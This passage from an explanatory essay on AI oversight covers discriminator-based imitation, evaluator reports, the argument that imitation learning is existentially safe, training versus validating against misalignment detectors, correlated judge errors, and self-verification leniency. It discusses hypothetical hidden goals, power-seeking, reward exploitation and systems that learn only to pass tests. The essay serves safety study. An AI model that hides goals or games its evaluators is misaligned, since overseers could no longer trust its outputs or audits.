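The proposal can teach a system only behavior that the person and the system can both produce in ways the discriminator can't tell apart. If the person can move only by walking and the system only by crawling, the system learns nothing. The person also has to understand which differences the discriminator relies on, so the discriminator may need to explain its scores. Christiano also assumes that the discriminator can learn to tell success from failure, which leaves the problem of the copied picture unsolved. Work beyond the person's ability would require a further method that builds on the trained system, and Christiano is less sure that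 such a method would work.

### Showing an evaluator how the system produced an output

An evaluator that scores quality directly, rather than comparing sources, can use information about how the system produced an output. A record of the pictures the system consulted would expose a simple copy, but not a copy of a picture memorised during training, because that copy would come from the system's weights.

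Taylor and colleagues describe Christiano's suggestion that the system should also write a report to help the evaluator. For a story, the report could list the works the story borrows from. But reporting plagiarism lowers the story's score, so training has to reward informative reports even when they reveal faults. Nobody has specified what a report must contain to reveal every kind of fault, including kinds the developers haven't thought of.

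A discriminator that compares the system's work with a person's can't usefully be given the system's internal state. Only the system's work comes with activations or weights, so the discriminator could identify the source from their presence. It would then score every generated output close to zero, and the scores would no longer indicate which outputs were better. RAL keeps malformed answers out of its discriminator's training for the same reason. An evaluator that doesn't make this comparison can examine the internals without this problem.

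### The case that imitation is comparatively safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) use indistinguishability to defend the narrower claim that an advanced system trained by supervised learning to imitate people probably wouldn't cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person.

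Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments against their view, including one from Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Krueger argues that a system that imitates human decisions should learn something close to human planning, but probably not exactly the same process. For example, a person might plan over a limited period while the system learns to plan without that limit, which could make gaining power look useful for almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system capable of taking over the world should also be able to distinguish human plans from unlimited ones. They argue that the training data contain plenty of evidence for the difference, because no human plan has ever begun with a successful takeover.

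In another argument, part of the network develops its own goal and imitates people only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter respond that some other part would still have to do the imitating. The part with the hidden goal would not make the predictions more accurate, so training would tend to degrade or repurpose it.

A commenter in a forum discussion of *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* objects that there are no data on what a person would do after suddenly gaining the power to dominate everyone else. Some people might well use it. The commenter still considers imitation likely to be safe, but only because they doubt that it would give a system such power. A system can be indistinguishable from a person in every situation that developers have tested and still behave differently in one that the training data don't cover because no person has ever faced it.

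The argument gives less support to methods that use a discriminator as a reward. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to supervised learning and note that a reinforcement learner chooses actions to maximise its reward, even if it could work out what people want. A generator trained against a discriminator is meant to imitate people, but it can exploit its reward, as the abstracts about oysters showed for a frozen judge. Cohen and Hutter's claim is also only about extinction. An accurate imitator could still invent preliminary results if the people it imitates sometimes do.

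### Reward, filter and audit

The same evaluator can have different jobs in oversight, and its errors have different consequences in each:

| Role | What the score determines | What happens to faults that the evaluator misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Which outputs become more probable | Training can make them more common |
| Filter | Whether anyone uses a finished output | They get through at their existing rate |
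| Audit | Whether developers trust the trained system | They remain unknown unless another check finds them |

Christiano's proposal includes a filter that rejects any action the discriminator attributes to the system rather than to the person it imitates. Suppose one output in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter stops 90% of dangerous outputs and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million outputs, it stops 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the outputs it rejects are harmless. The filter may still be worthwhile if people have the resources to review or replace those outputs. Christiano's filter would perform even worse if the system imitated the person well, because the discriminator would then have little basis for telling their actions apart.

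An audit works best if training has not already used the same evaluator. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of developers whose training ideas would produce a misaligned system, one that doesn't behave as intended, 90% of the time. Suppose their test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If they train 100 systems and test each one afterwards, nine of the ten aligned systems and nine of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so half of the systems that pass are aligned. If they instead train every system until it passes, and this teaches the systems only to pass, all 100 pass but only ten are aligned.

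The post compares this with offering money to the first passer-by who can translate a phrase into French. The winner probably speaks French, unless a poster on the previous corner displayed the phrase and everyone looked it up. The post also concedes that a test helps less if aligned systems are rarer and the test is weaker. If 1% of systems are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, only about 2% of the systems that pass are aligned.

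Training against an evaluator can also lead to real improvement, as RAL's multiplication results show, but the evaluator's own score can't show how much of the improvement is real. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, adds that most training objectives already correlate somewhat with alignment. It argues that developers must choose which measures to train on and which to hold back, and that the held-back measures determine how well they can measure alignment later. A held-back measure also loses value if developers keep changing the training until the system passes, because they are then selecting for systems that pass.

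### Held-out evaluators can share the same errors

A held-out evaluator helps only if it detects faults that the evaluator used in training misses. Suppose 10% of outputs have a fault, evaluator A detects 80% of the faulty outputs, and training against A removes exactly those. A now reports no faults, although 2% of the original number of outputs are still faulty. If evaluator B detects 80% of the remaining faults, it reports 1.6%. If B misses nearly the same faults as A and detects only 10% of the remaining ones, it reports 0.2%, which makes the system look much better than it is.

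Recent measurements suggest that shared errors are common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with cheaper, faster models built to make rubric decisions. Their errors were correlated, and the LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev. The correlation remained when more capable versions of the LLM judges were used. The paper can't determine the cause, which may be that the human raters disagreed about some of the items. A second evaluator of a different design may therefore provide less independent evidence than it appears to.

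Models can also be especially lenient towards their own errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions about medical images, then check answers with their sources hidden. When checking their own answers, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. For a model that accepts 60% of another model's errors, this would correspond to accepting 78% to 93% of its own.

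Asking the model to solve the problem again without seeing its first answer didn't help much, because the model made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. Identifying a visual detail that separated two possible answers, then having the model record that detail without seeing either answer, helped more. This lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that didn't depend on the proposed answer.

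These models were prompted to check answers but weren't trained as discriminators, so the figures don't apply directly to GAD or VARL. But the discriminators in both methods start as copies of the generator and may inherit its blind spots. Training on references can correct a shared error only if the references reveal it. For a final audit, a developer would do better with an evaluator from another model family and, where possible, a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

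### Whether judging is easier than producing

Oversight of a capable system would be easier if models could recognise good work before they could produce it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured this in language models that summarised texts and did small reasoning tasks. For each task, they compared three results:

- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer.
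- **Judging:** the quality of the better-scoring of two answers, according to a model trained to predict whether an answer contains flaws. (They call it a discriminator, but it is a learned verifier.)
- **Critique:** the quality of the answer chosen by having the model write a criticism of each one and checking whether the criticisms were valid and how severe they were.

Judging and critique both improved on generation, except when the models couldn't do the task at all. For summaries, the models' judging was also better than their critiques, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The models apparently had information about flaws that they couldn't or didn't put into words. Some of that information may have concerned style. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the learned verifier could recognise who had written a summary and how often that person's summaries had flaws. For addition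 and one reading test, critique was better than judging.

Critiques have an advantage over single scores for oversight because they give people something to check. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques to help them. Saunders and colleagues also warn that evaluation isn't always easier than generation. For example, judging a plan to solve climate change raises difficult economic questions, and judging the answers can require further climate predictions.

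Later work sometimes uses "generation-verification gap" in nearly the opposite sense. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of problems for which at least one of $K$ answers is correct, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. A large gap here means that the verifier often fails to pick a correct answer when there is one. In *R2E-Gym*, for example, the learned verifier left a gap of 21.6 points, and adding tests reduced it to 13.4.

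Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the gap in its original sense and show that it changes during training. They fine-tuned open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with enough training. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

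Despite their advantage in judging, the models still accepted outdated answers after Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version. They stopped producing the old answer but judged both it and the new one correct. The new training data contained nothing indicating that the old answer was wrong. An evaluator could similarly keep approving outdated medical advice or an obsolete programming interface after the generator has learned the current version.

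GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern when tested on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When a fact had little coverage on the web, the models could neither produce nor recognise it. With more coverage they could recognise it but not produce it, and with plenty they could do both. Davidson and colleagues distinguish such factual gaps between recognising and producing an answer from computational gaps, as in Sudoku, and aesthetic gaps, where nobody can measure the result objectively. How easily a model recognises facts is therefore weak evidence of how easily it could judge a research proposal.

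Even when judging an output is easier than generating it, the evaluator's ability relative to the generator matters. RAL worked best with discriminators several times larger than the generators, but developers overseeing their most capable system don't have a much more capable model to use as the discriminator. Researchers could test how much this matters by training a large generator against a much smaller discriminator on a task with a hidden verifier, then measuring how much smaller the discriminator can be before its score stops tracking correctness.
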